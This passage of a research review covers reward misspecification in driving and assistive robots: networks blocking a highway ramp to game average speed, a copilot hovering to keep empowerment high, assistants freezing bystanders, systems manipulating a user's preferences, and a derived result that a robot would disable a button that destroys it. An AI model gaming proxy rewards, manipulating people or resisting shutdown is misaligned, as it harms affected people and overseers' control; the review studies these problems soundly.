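Small networks let the controlled cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp. The average speed rose, because the highway cars greatly outnumbered the ramp cars and no longer had to make room for them. But the average commute became much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

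An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen at once. Nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 1,100 metres to go. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 22 metres per second. If it stays where it is, the other nine drive at 25.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the ten cars | 22 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
| Travel time of the nine highway cars, added up | 450 s | 396 s |
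| Travel time of the ramp car | 50 s | No limit |
| Total after five minutes | 500 s | 696 s and rising |

The nine highway drivers save 6 seconds each. If the ramp car waits for more than a minute before driving off at 25 metres per second, the ten cars lose time overall. The average speed does not reflect this loss, because a stopped car counts as zero at each moment whether it has waited ten seconds or an hour. At these speeds, blocking the ramp raises the average whenever there are at least eight highway cars for each ramp car.

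The network gains because highway drivers go faster when nobody merges in front of them. A courtesy term that covered only those drivers would therefore reinforce the blockade. The people on the ramp are worse off, including the controlled cars' own passengers.

### Larger networks and other proxies

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their networks by a factor of at least 100. The switch from merging to blocking was sudden, so extrapolating from small networks would have given a designer little warning. Letting the network adjust acceleration in smaller steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

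The researchers tried three other proxies in traffic. Penalising lane changes too lightly lowered the true reward, as did measuring speed only near the merge, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not. The researchers compare measuring speed in only one place to a city that monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Of the nine proxies they studied across traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game, five lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly.

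They also tested three programs for detecting the problem, which compared each network's actions with those of a network that people had checked. Seven of the 23 networks trained on average speed were problematic. Given one problematic and one acceptable network, the programs picked out the problematic one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

These results are from 2022, and the networks were small even then. The network checked for this task had a single layer of four units. Modern models are easily large enough to learn blocking, so the size at which it appeared matters little now. Later researchers have used the ramp scenario mainly to test fixes.

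### Repairs tested on the ramp

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why average speed looked like a good proxy. When the controlled cars drive roughly like people, higher average speeds correlate with shorter total travel times. The correlation breaks down once the network starts blocking the ramp, because human drivers rarely stop there indefinitely. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in this task, but they measured it on networks during training rather than on human-like driving.

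The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to penalise the network for spending time in situations that human-like driving rarely produces. The network maximises

proxy reward − λ · √χ², where χ² = Σ μ(s)² / μ_base(s) − 1.

Here μ(s) is the share of time the network spends in situation s, μ_base(s) is the share under human-like driving, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If human-like driving leaves a car standing on the ramp 1 per cent of the time, doubling that share to 2 per cent gives a √χ² of only 0.1, while raising it to 30 per cent gives 2.9. The penalty is therefore small for minor departures from normal driving and large for a blockade.

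The true reward in this version of the task is minus the total travel time of all vehicles. Human-like driving scored −2,280, and a network trained on average speed without the penalty scored −57,380, about 25 times worse. A network trained with the penalty scored −1,150, close to the −930 of a network trained directly on travel time.

However, that result uses the best of several λ values, which the researchers identified by looking at the true reward. Their theory gives a formula for λ, but it requires knowing how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. The penalty also discourages stopping on a ramp forever, but it would do little to prevent cutting in, because human drivers commonly do that too.

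Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their tests, this gave better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the designer still has to assume a correlation.

Another approach is to correct the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a learned correction to the designer's reward. The method trains a network on the current reward, then shows a judge pairs of drives, one by that network and one by a reference driver. Where the judge's preference conflicts with the reward, the method mostly lowers the score of the rejected drive and leaves the preferred one alone. It then trains again on the corrected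 reward.

On the ramp, the repaired reward produced better traffic than the reference driver, and it still did when the researchers trained on it for longer. It matched the best competing method there without clearly beating it, but did better in their other tasks. The researchers used a simulation to rank drives by the true reward, which already accounted for the people on the ramp. A passenger on the highway choosing between the same two drives might well prefer the one with the blockade.

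### What published driving rewards count

The mistake in the average-speed reward was deliberate, but researchers have made similar ones unintentionally. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they usually got help from the papers' authors.

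They propose eight checks. Four are for finding errors: rewarding a way of driving instead of its results, ranking trips differently from how nearly everyone would, accepting too much risk, and leaving loopholes that trained cars exploit. The other four cover warning signs: leaving out a result that matters, counting one twice, tuning the reward by trial and error, and describing the task incompletely.

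Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly failed the first check. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the car that crashed the higher score. In one of them, a car going 5 metres per second earned 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving made up for a crash. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. These rewards favour a car that crashes often over one that stays parked, though they don't make crashing a goal, because a completed trip scores higher still.

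The third check asks how much crash risk a reward accepts in return for progress. It finds the share of successful trips, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same score:

score(parked) = p · score(success) + (1 − p) · score(crash).

One of the two rewards that passed the second check was for crossing a junction. The car lost 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. Staying parked for the full 20 seconds scored −1, crossing in 4 seconds scored 0.8, and crashing halfway scored −10.1. Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car crosses safely on more than 83.5% of trips, which allows a crash on nearly one trip in six.

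The most cautious of the nine rewards allowed about one collision per kilometre. The researchers estimated that it would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These calculations use assumed trip lengths and speeds and ignore discounting, which most of the papers used in training. Errors in those assumptions are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

A designer might keep the collision penalty low on purpose, because a car that has just started training may learn never to move if the penalty is heavy. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driving policy, or raising the penalty as the car improves.

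They also list the terms of all ten rewards, which makes it possible to count those that concern other road users:

| Term | Rewards that include it |
|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions | 8 |
| Penalty for driving onto the pavement or into the oncoming lane | 2 |
| Reward for distance from the nearest vehicle | 1 |
| Bonus for overtaking | 1 |
| Penalty for making someone else brake or wait | 0 |

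Other people therefore appear in these rewards almost entirely as things to avoid hitting. Of the remaining nine papers, one penalised getting close to other vehicles, and another penalised having the turn signal on, which discourages the car from warning the drivers around it.

The second check works for inconvenience as well as crashes. Most people would rather have a car lose one second than make five drivers brake hard. A reward that counts only the car's own time and collisions gives the hard braking a higher score, no matter how many drivers have to brake.

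Trial and error is unlikely to reveal this. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them until the car drove satisfactorily. Such adjustment probably catches obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles. A driver braking behind a car that otherwise drives well is easier to miss, especially if the team is watching its own car.

One proposal from Knox and colleagues is to express every result in money and add up the gains and losses of everyone affected, which would bring other people into the reward. Governments already put a monetary value on some risks, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million. Money would give the passenger's delay and the other driver's delay a common unit, which the courtesy term lacks. But if the values reflect what people would pay, a rich passenger's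 minute could outweigh several minutes of other people's time.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers paid too little attention to designing rewards for driving. It adds that the same weaknesses affect conventional planners' objectives. Knox and colleagues recommend their checks for rewards learned from data, and the checks would work equally well on rewards drafted by a language model.

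### Treating the written reward as evidence

Since designers will leave things out, a robot could treat the written reward as evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the robot infer which intentions would have led a reasonably competent designer to write that reward for the situations the designer had in mind.

Let w be the weights that the designer wrote down and w* the weights they intended. The method assumes that

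P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is how well, judged by w*, a robot following w would do in the situations the designer considered. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible w*. If two intentions would have led to the same behaviour in those situations, the written reward cannot tell them apart, and the robot has to keep both in mind.

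The robot then plans cautiously by sampling possible intentions and choosing the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest. Maximising the average score would not be enough, because it treats an uncertain reward like a certain one with the same average.

The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map contained dirt, grass and a target, and the written reward gave no useful guidance about lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava. A robot that followed the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, and the method still helped. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as the target.

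Another version resembles the highway ramp case. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on the designer's map but different readings on the test map, and the cautious robot went only to targets that both sensors recognised. Similarly, average speed and travel time favour the same behaviour in ordinary traffic but different behaviour when a car blocks the ramp. A robot that considered both as possible aims would probably let the car merge, since blocking scores very badly on travel time. But travel time would have to be on its list of possible aims.

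### When the missing feature is another person's delay

The merging example shows when the method would protect another driver. Cutting in delays that driver by 3 seconds, and merging behind delays the robot car by 4. Suppose the written reward subtracts one point for each second of the robot car's own delay and ignores everyone else's. The robot car assigns equal probability to two possibilities: the designer doesn't care about other drivers' delay, or wants to subtract 2 points for each second of it.

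If the designer tested the car only on an empty road, both intentions would have led to the same driving, so each remains 50 per cent likely. In the merge, cutting in scores −6 under the less favourable intention, and merging behind scores −4 under either. The cautious car compares these worst-case scores and merges behind. A car that compared average scores would cut in, because cutting in averages −3 and merging behind averages −4.

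The result changes if the designer's tests included such a merge. A designer who cared about other drivers could have written a better reward, one that counted their delay and made the car merge behind. If that was the only alternative and β is 1, a designer who cared would have written the selfish reward 12 per cent of the time, and one who didn't care 98 per cent of the time. The probability that the designer cares therefore falls from 50 to 11 per cent. With five such merges in the tests, it falls below 0.01 per cent, and even a cautious robot car would almost certainly cut in.

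So the method helps when the situations the designer considered did not include other drivers. If other drivers were present and the designer overlooked what happened to them, the method backfires, because the robot infers that the designer left them out on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers is simple and leave systematic errors to later work. Ignoring people outside the car is one such error, judging by the ten rewards above.

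The robot must also be able to represent the inconvenience. It can measure another car's braking, but it has no sensor for the driver's fear. Lava produces unusual sensor readings, but a driver braking a little harder than they would like looks like ordinary traffic.

The Lavaland robot could usually go round the lava, but in dense traffic nearly every plan affects someone. A car that treats every effect on people as potentially terrible could therefore get stuck, as the older planners did. The Lavaland researchers note that their robot has a similar drawback, because it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

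### Asking what the designer expected

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) turns such questions into a method. It argues that looking for the designer's one true reward can fail because the designer may be wrong about how the world works. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches, and the designer is wrong about which one is safe. Any reward that looks right to the designer makes the robot press the dangerous switch. The designer's expectation that the robot will end up safe is still a usable goal.

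Their method needs a model of what the designer believes about the robot and its surroundings. It uses this model to find situations that would never occur if the robot followed the written reward perfectly, which the designer may want to avoid, and situations that would always occur, which the designer may want the robot to reach. The robot then looks for a plan that avoids the first kind and reaches the second in the real world. If there is none, it asks about the situations that make such a plan impossible.

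In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the robot asked an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task. It took less than four minutes on average even in the slowest task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, broke about one to six of the designer's expectations. The new method broke none, but it had an accurate model of the designer's beliefs and always got correct answers. Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test it with people or in traffic.

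This approach might work well on the ramp. A designer who chose average speed presumably expected every car to merge, so a car standing on the ramp indefinitely would be on the list of situations to avoid. The cut-in is harder because the result depends on what the designer believes about other drivers. If the designer believes that they never react, the best plan in the designer's model is to merge behind the other car, and a driver braking hard goes on the list. If the designer knows that drivers brake for a car that cuts in, the written reward makes cutting in the best plan in the designer's model too, so the robot has no reason to ask.

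Even when the robot asks, it asks the designer, not the driver who has to brake. A designer who thinks only of the passengers could truthfully answer that it is acceptable for the car to make other people brake.

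## Objectives that protect people's options, beliefs and preferences

A courteous robot needs an estimate of what the other person wants, and if the estimate is wrong, it will accommodate preferences the person doesn't have. Some researchers try to avoid needing this estimate by designing robots that protect a person's ability to act, whatever the person chooses to do.

### Counting what a person can still do

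Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Suppose a person stands on a grid and can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. If every move works as intended, their empowerment over one step is the base-2 logarithm of the number of squares they could end up on.

| Where the person is | Possible squares | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits |
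| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Boxed in by four blocks | 1 | 0 bits |
| Boxed in, with one block removed | 2 | 1 bit |

A robot that wants to raise this number will move a block out of the way without knowing where the person is going.

When actions have uncertain results, the definition for a situation s is

E(s) = max [H(S_T) − H(S_T | A)].

A is the person's sequence of actions, S_T is the situation T steps later, H is entropy, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. The second term removes variety that the person does not control. If each of two buttons opens one of two doors at random, there are two possible outcomes, but the person's empowerment is zero because it makes no difference which button they press.

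Many of the manoeuvres in earlier sections reduce empowerment. In Sadigh's lane-blocking experiment, the robot car occupied two of three lanes. Counting only the choice of lane, this cuts the driver's empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero. A car that protected empowerment would avoid this even if it didn't know which lane the driver preferred, and even if the driver was happy in the third lane.

### Helping without guessing the goal

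Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the robot's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human,

where c sets how much empowerment counts. They illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that guesses goals wrongly infers B and opens only that. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

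A simulation compared a robot that inferred a person's goal with one that followed the empowerment objective. Four heavy blocks surrounded the person on a grid, and the robot could move them. When the robot had to choose between two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.57 steps on average. The person succeeded in only 55 per cent of trials when the true goal was missing from the robot's list, and in 50 per cent when every square was a possible goal. The robot sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new information, so the robot left the block there. With the empowerment objective, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

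Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A "copilot" program could override their commands but could not see the site. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so the copilot used a rough substitute, the variance of the lander's final positions in ten random simulated continuations. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without the extra term (p < 0.0001).

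The copilot helped by steadying the lander, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Players said this gave them less control over the side thrusters. They rated their control of the lander higher with the empowerment copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, so the lander never landed. Du and colleagues attribute this to an excessive emphasis on stability. A more general problem is that people often get what they want by using up their options, and an objective that only counts options penalises them for it. Landing, for example, leaves the lander with far fewer places it can go than hovering does. Hovering was specification gaming because it kept empowerment, the proxy for help, high without helping the player land.

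### Helping one person at another's expense

The copilot had only one person to help, but *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its simulated grids, an assistant maximises the empowerment of one person, the user, while the bystander also tries to reach a goal. The two people do not compete, because each gets a separate reward and, in the example grids, both can stand on the goal square at once.

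In one grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It pushed a box into a hallway, which helped the user but shut the bystander in, and it never pulled the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. The bystander also lost empowerment in a grid where the assistant could only push boxes, and in one where the assistant had no body and could move any box. In a fourth grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. It did so more and more as training went on, probably because a frozen bystander cannot get in the user's way. The results were similar with three other measures of the user's options, including a count of the squares within reach.

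To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues generated 110 versions of the first grid with the goal and a key in different places. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. The current version of the paper adds 400 randomly generated grids. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of them, depending on its abilities and objective. The generator starts the user off hemmed in by boxes, so these figures are not estimates of how often an assistant would disempower bystanders in an ordinary home or hospital.

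The paper also proves that the bystander ends up worse off if the assistant takes enough actions that trade the bystander's empowerment for the user's, and its other actions don't make up for the loss. This follows almost directly from the conditions, but it helps identify risky situations. An assistant that helps the user by closing a bottleneck meets the first condition. The blocked highway ramp in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation was a bottleneck of this kind.

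The obvious repair is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, while the bystander's rose. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which would be difficult in a crowd.

### Combining several people's power fairly

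Another weakness of a simple sum is that a large gain for one person can outweigh the loss of another's last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a formula that limits such trade-offs.

It starts from goals instead of actions. For every goal g that a person might have, C_g is their chance of reaching it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

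I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, summed over all possible goals,

where ζ is greater than 1, and the researchers suggest 2. Someone who can reliably reach any of k goals therefore has log₂ k bits. With ζ at 2, two certain options are worth 1 bit, while four options that each work half the time are worth nothing. The robot doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it does need a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one.

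The formula for combining everyone's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people.

The number ξ, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. The table compares it with a simple sum, for a user and a bystander who can reliably reach a given number of goals:

| User's options | Bystander's options | Sum of bits | P, with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
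| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | −0.17 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | −0.001 |

A robot that maximised the sum would take away the bystander's choice in order to give the user eight options. Under P, no number of options for the user would justify that.

The protection weakens as more people benefit. Heitzig and Potham prove that cutting one person from two options to one is never worthwhile if at most 2^ξ − 1 others, who also start with two options, gain from it. When ξ is 1, this guarantee holds only if no more than one other person gains. If two others each went from two options to more than four, the robot would accept the trade. Protecting one driver against the combined gains of a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10.

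The full objective also adds up P over time and allows for uncertainty, giving extra weight to moments and outcomes in which people have little power. The robot usually picks actions that score well, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the formula may leave out something important about power.

### What the formula predicts

One of the four behaviours that Heitzig and Potham derive in toy models concerns how many options a robot should offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, the robot should offer about six options, and the person gets the one they wanted about 60 per cent of the time. Under the original empowerment measure, the robot would offer as many options as possible.

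Another result is that the robot may ask the person to confirm their answer before it obeys. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1 per cent. Their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once, and it eventually obeys because otherwise the person could never reach the goal.

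The robot also commits in advance to how it will respond to a person's actions. People can plan better if they know what the robot will do, so predictability increases their power. Sagheb and colleagues' robot car had the opposite incentive, because it kept its influence by being hard to predict.

In the last result, an objective meant to protect people's control gives the robot a reason to take one form of control away from them. The robot usually lets a person pause it, unless it expects them to do so too often or its help is too valuable to interrupt. But it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if someone pressed it.

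These four results are mathematical derivations, and each involves only one person, so they don't use the part of the formula that combines several people. The researchers also expect the robot to follow social norms and, in most cases, to divide resources equally, but they offer these as hypotheses and leave experiments to a companion paper. The evidence that empowerment can help real people therefore still comes from Du and colleagues' game, which had one player and used a rough substitute for empowerment.

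One hypothesis is that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other. If everyone expects others to cooperate, more people may reach their goals, even if the expectation is wrong. So protecting people's options does not necessarily protect their understanding of what is going on.

### Changes to what people believe

*Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2022) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in what someone knows or believes that a system causes but its objective does not explicitly specify. The robot that carried one plate caused such an effect, because the person wrongly concluded that carrying two was hard for it. If a robot moves the cake out of the fridge unseen, it also causes a false belief, because a person who still thinks the cake is there is now mistaken. Other epistemic side effects leave people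 not knowing something, or give them a true belief that leads them into harm.

The researchers' remedy applies when a robot finishes its work before a person starts theirs. At the end, the robot receives an extra reward proportional to

V(h, s),

which is how well the person can expect to do from then on. Here s is the actual state of the world, and h is what the person has observed. The formula needs both because the person acts on what they have seen, but the results depend on how things really are. Since the robot does not know what the person wants, it averages V over several possibilities.

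In a simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal. It then puts everything in the nearer cupboard, which saves it time. A person who comes in for the dishes looks in the wrong place and loses 7 points. With the extra reward, the robot gives up 4 points to put each item back where the person expects it.

Klassen and colleagues also tested a robot that considers the person's interests but assumes they can see everything. It knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign because a person who could see the water would not need one. The person slipped and lost 10 points. The robot with the full method walked around the sign and lost 2 points.

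A courtesy term would lead to the same mistake if its model of the person assumed perfect knowledge. In the kitchen, however, the robot gains nothing from the person's false belief and only saves itself some effort. By Sagheb and colleagues' definition, this is not influence, even though the person is worse off.

In another test, a cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food, eats it and gets sick. The robot with the full method closes the door, which protects the person by keeping them ignorant. This gets the same reward as any honest warning that works equally well. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises false beliefs only when these lower the person's expected reward. It would therefore allow a helpful deception, as when the robot pulled a table the wrong way and left its partner better off. Li and colleagues' honesty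 term, by contrast, penalises the false belief itself.

The kitchen tests used hand-written rules for how the person behaves. The method still needs a range of guesses about the person's preferences, and it assumes that the robot's actions do not change those preferences.

### When the robot can change what people want

A courteous robot car tries to limit how much it inconveniences other drivers. But a driver whom robot cars cut off every morning may get used to it and mind it less. If the car measures inconvenience by how much the driver minds at the time, it can do better on its objective by wearing down the driver's objections than by leaving more room.

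*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem by letting a person's reward function depend on their changing preferences, beliefs and emotions. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at +100. If the system then does nothing, he goes back to his original views.

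Over ten steps, the best plan depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose judgement counts | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, while one that maximises his final judgement will do so even with only one step of planning. The objective "minimise the person's cost" does not specify which of Bob's judgements to use.

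Using Bob's original preferences also has problems, although it seems safer. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him that way, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wish would encourage him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

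The numbers alone are not enough to decide who should be the judge. The same numbers could describe a rehabilitation robot whose patient hates an exercise at first and later values it, and many people would want that robot to persist. The reward function does not record what distinguishes the two cases, which is whether the change is good and how it came about.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Planning only one step ahead rules out some slow manipulation, but it still favors clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and reduces trust later. Another objective forbids making the person's preferences differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. In most of their examples, the only plan this allows is to do nothing. A more flexible objective allows influence if every version of the person that the system could bring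 about would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as with no system at all, but in Bob's case this also allows only doing nothing.

The researchers conclude that designers can either limit a system to help that is unambiguously good, and risk it doing very little, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting that wrong. On the road, the cautious option can leave a car unable to make progress, as with the moving-obstacle planners that could not merge. Doing nothing is also harder to define for a car than for a recommendation system, because a car that stops acting in traffic still takes up space and other drivers have to react to it.

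Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that technology will shape what people want and propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift preferences relative to a baseline. They draw on research showing that people form their preferences partly through what they do and how they are asked about them, so a robot that asks a driver what they want may affect the answer. In traffic, the limit would also have to cover all robot cars together. A commuter may meet hundreds of them, and each could stay within its own limit while together they taught the commuter to expect, and eventually accept, being cut off.

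## Assertive driving in cars on public roads

Some San Francisco commuters already share their route with many cars that run the same driving software. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). For years these cars had a reputation for driving too politely.

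### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from late 2025, reports that Waymo's cars had begun to drive more assertively. Bindley writes that a Waymo reaching a stop sign at the same time as another car used to let the other car go first, but describes a recent one at a four-way stop that set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled another Waymo over for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, was surprised when a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

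The general change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", that it could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. One regular passenger remembered sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Waymos now go round a stopped delivery truck even if they have to cross a double yellow line. Ludwick presents this as a conflict between the rule against crossing the line and the rule against obstructing traffic. Ludwick would not comment on specific cases of rule-breaking, and Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

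WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* gives another of Waymo's reasons, that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable. That may be true for someone meeting a Waymo for the first time, but Schreiber had learned to expect the old behaviour. A software update can make that expectation wrong across a whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers who become more aggressive don't all do so at the same time.

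Assertive driving does not always influence anyone. The car that accelerated behind Schreiber saved time without him having to do anything differently. WDEF also reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. This was influence if the pedestrian hurried and the car got away sooner as a result, but WDEF doesn't mention how the pedestrian reacted. Going round a truck can also affect an oncoming driver. In Sun and colleagues' simulation of nearly the same situation, the car's courtesy weight determined whether it forced the other driver to brake. Ludwick doesn't explain how much the oncoming driver's delay counts.

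Complaints continued in 2026. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents, including alleged failures to yield to pedestrians, in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in November a Waymo tailgated highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 and tried to get around them. A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to construction zones rather than assertiveness.

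The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rates were 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). These figures compare cities, not versions of the software, so they don't show whether assertive driving explains the smaller difference in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, after witnesses had begun to notice the more assertive style, and attributed most of them to human drivers' mistakes.

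These records show that the cars can be assertive and still crash less than human drivers do, but not how often other people prevented a crash by braking or stepping back.

### A rolling stop with seven conditions

In Tesla's case, a public document shows exactly what the designers asked for. In October 2020, the company gave some customers a version of Full Self-Driving Beta, its driver-assistance software, that could roll through an all-way stop without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

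- The setting was on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was going slower than 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- The car had a good enough view as it approached.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The software did what Tesla had specified, so the rolling stops were not specification gaming. The specification itself allowed the car to pass a stop sign without stopping completely, which the sign forbids. The report therefore counts all 53,822 affected cars as having the defect.

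Tesla met the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided on a recall to turn the function off with a software update. The function had existed for 15 months by then. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "there were no safety issues".

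The function was supposed to work only when nobody was there to be inconvenienced, so Musk had a point, but two of the conditions depend on what the software detects. A full stop gives the car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed, and the cyclist more time to get out of the way. Tesla acknowledges in its report that entering a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

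A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars, and incomplete stops were again among the problems (Fortune, 2023). Tesla had said that later software would keep the rolling stop turned off, so these stops probably had another cause. For example, the software might have misread the junction or learned a habit from human drivers. There was no list of conditions this time, so the cause can't be confirmed.

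### Letting the customer choose

The first of the seven conditions let the person in the car decide whether it rolled through stop signs. The function came with a driving style called "Assertive", which, according to CarExpert, also kept a smaller gap to the car in front and changed lanes more often.

Tesla introduced a more extreme style, "Mad Max", in October 2025. The release notes, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, describe "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" style. Asianet Newsable's *NHTSA Reportedly Probing Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assist Mode For Safety Details* reports that Tesla also shared a customer's post that described the car weaving through traffic and recommended the mode to people running late.

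NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about its "Mad Max" mode and said the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). The agency had already begun investigating 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports are not evidence about "Mad Max" because they predate it.

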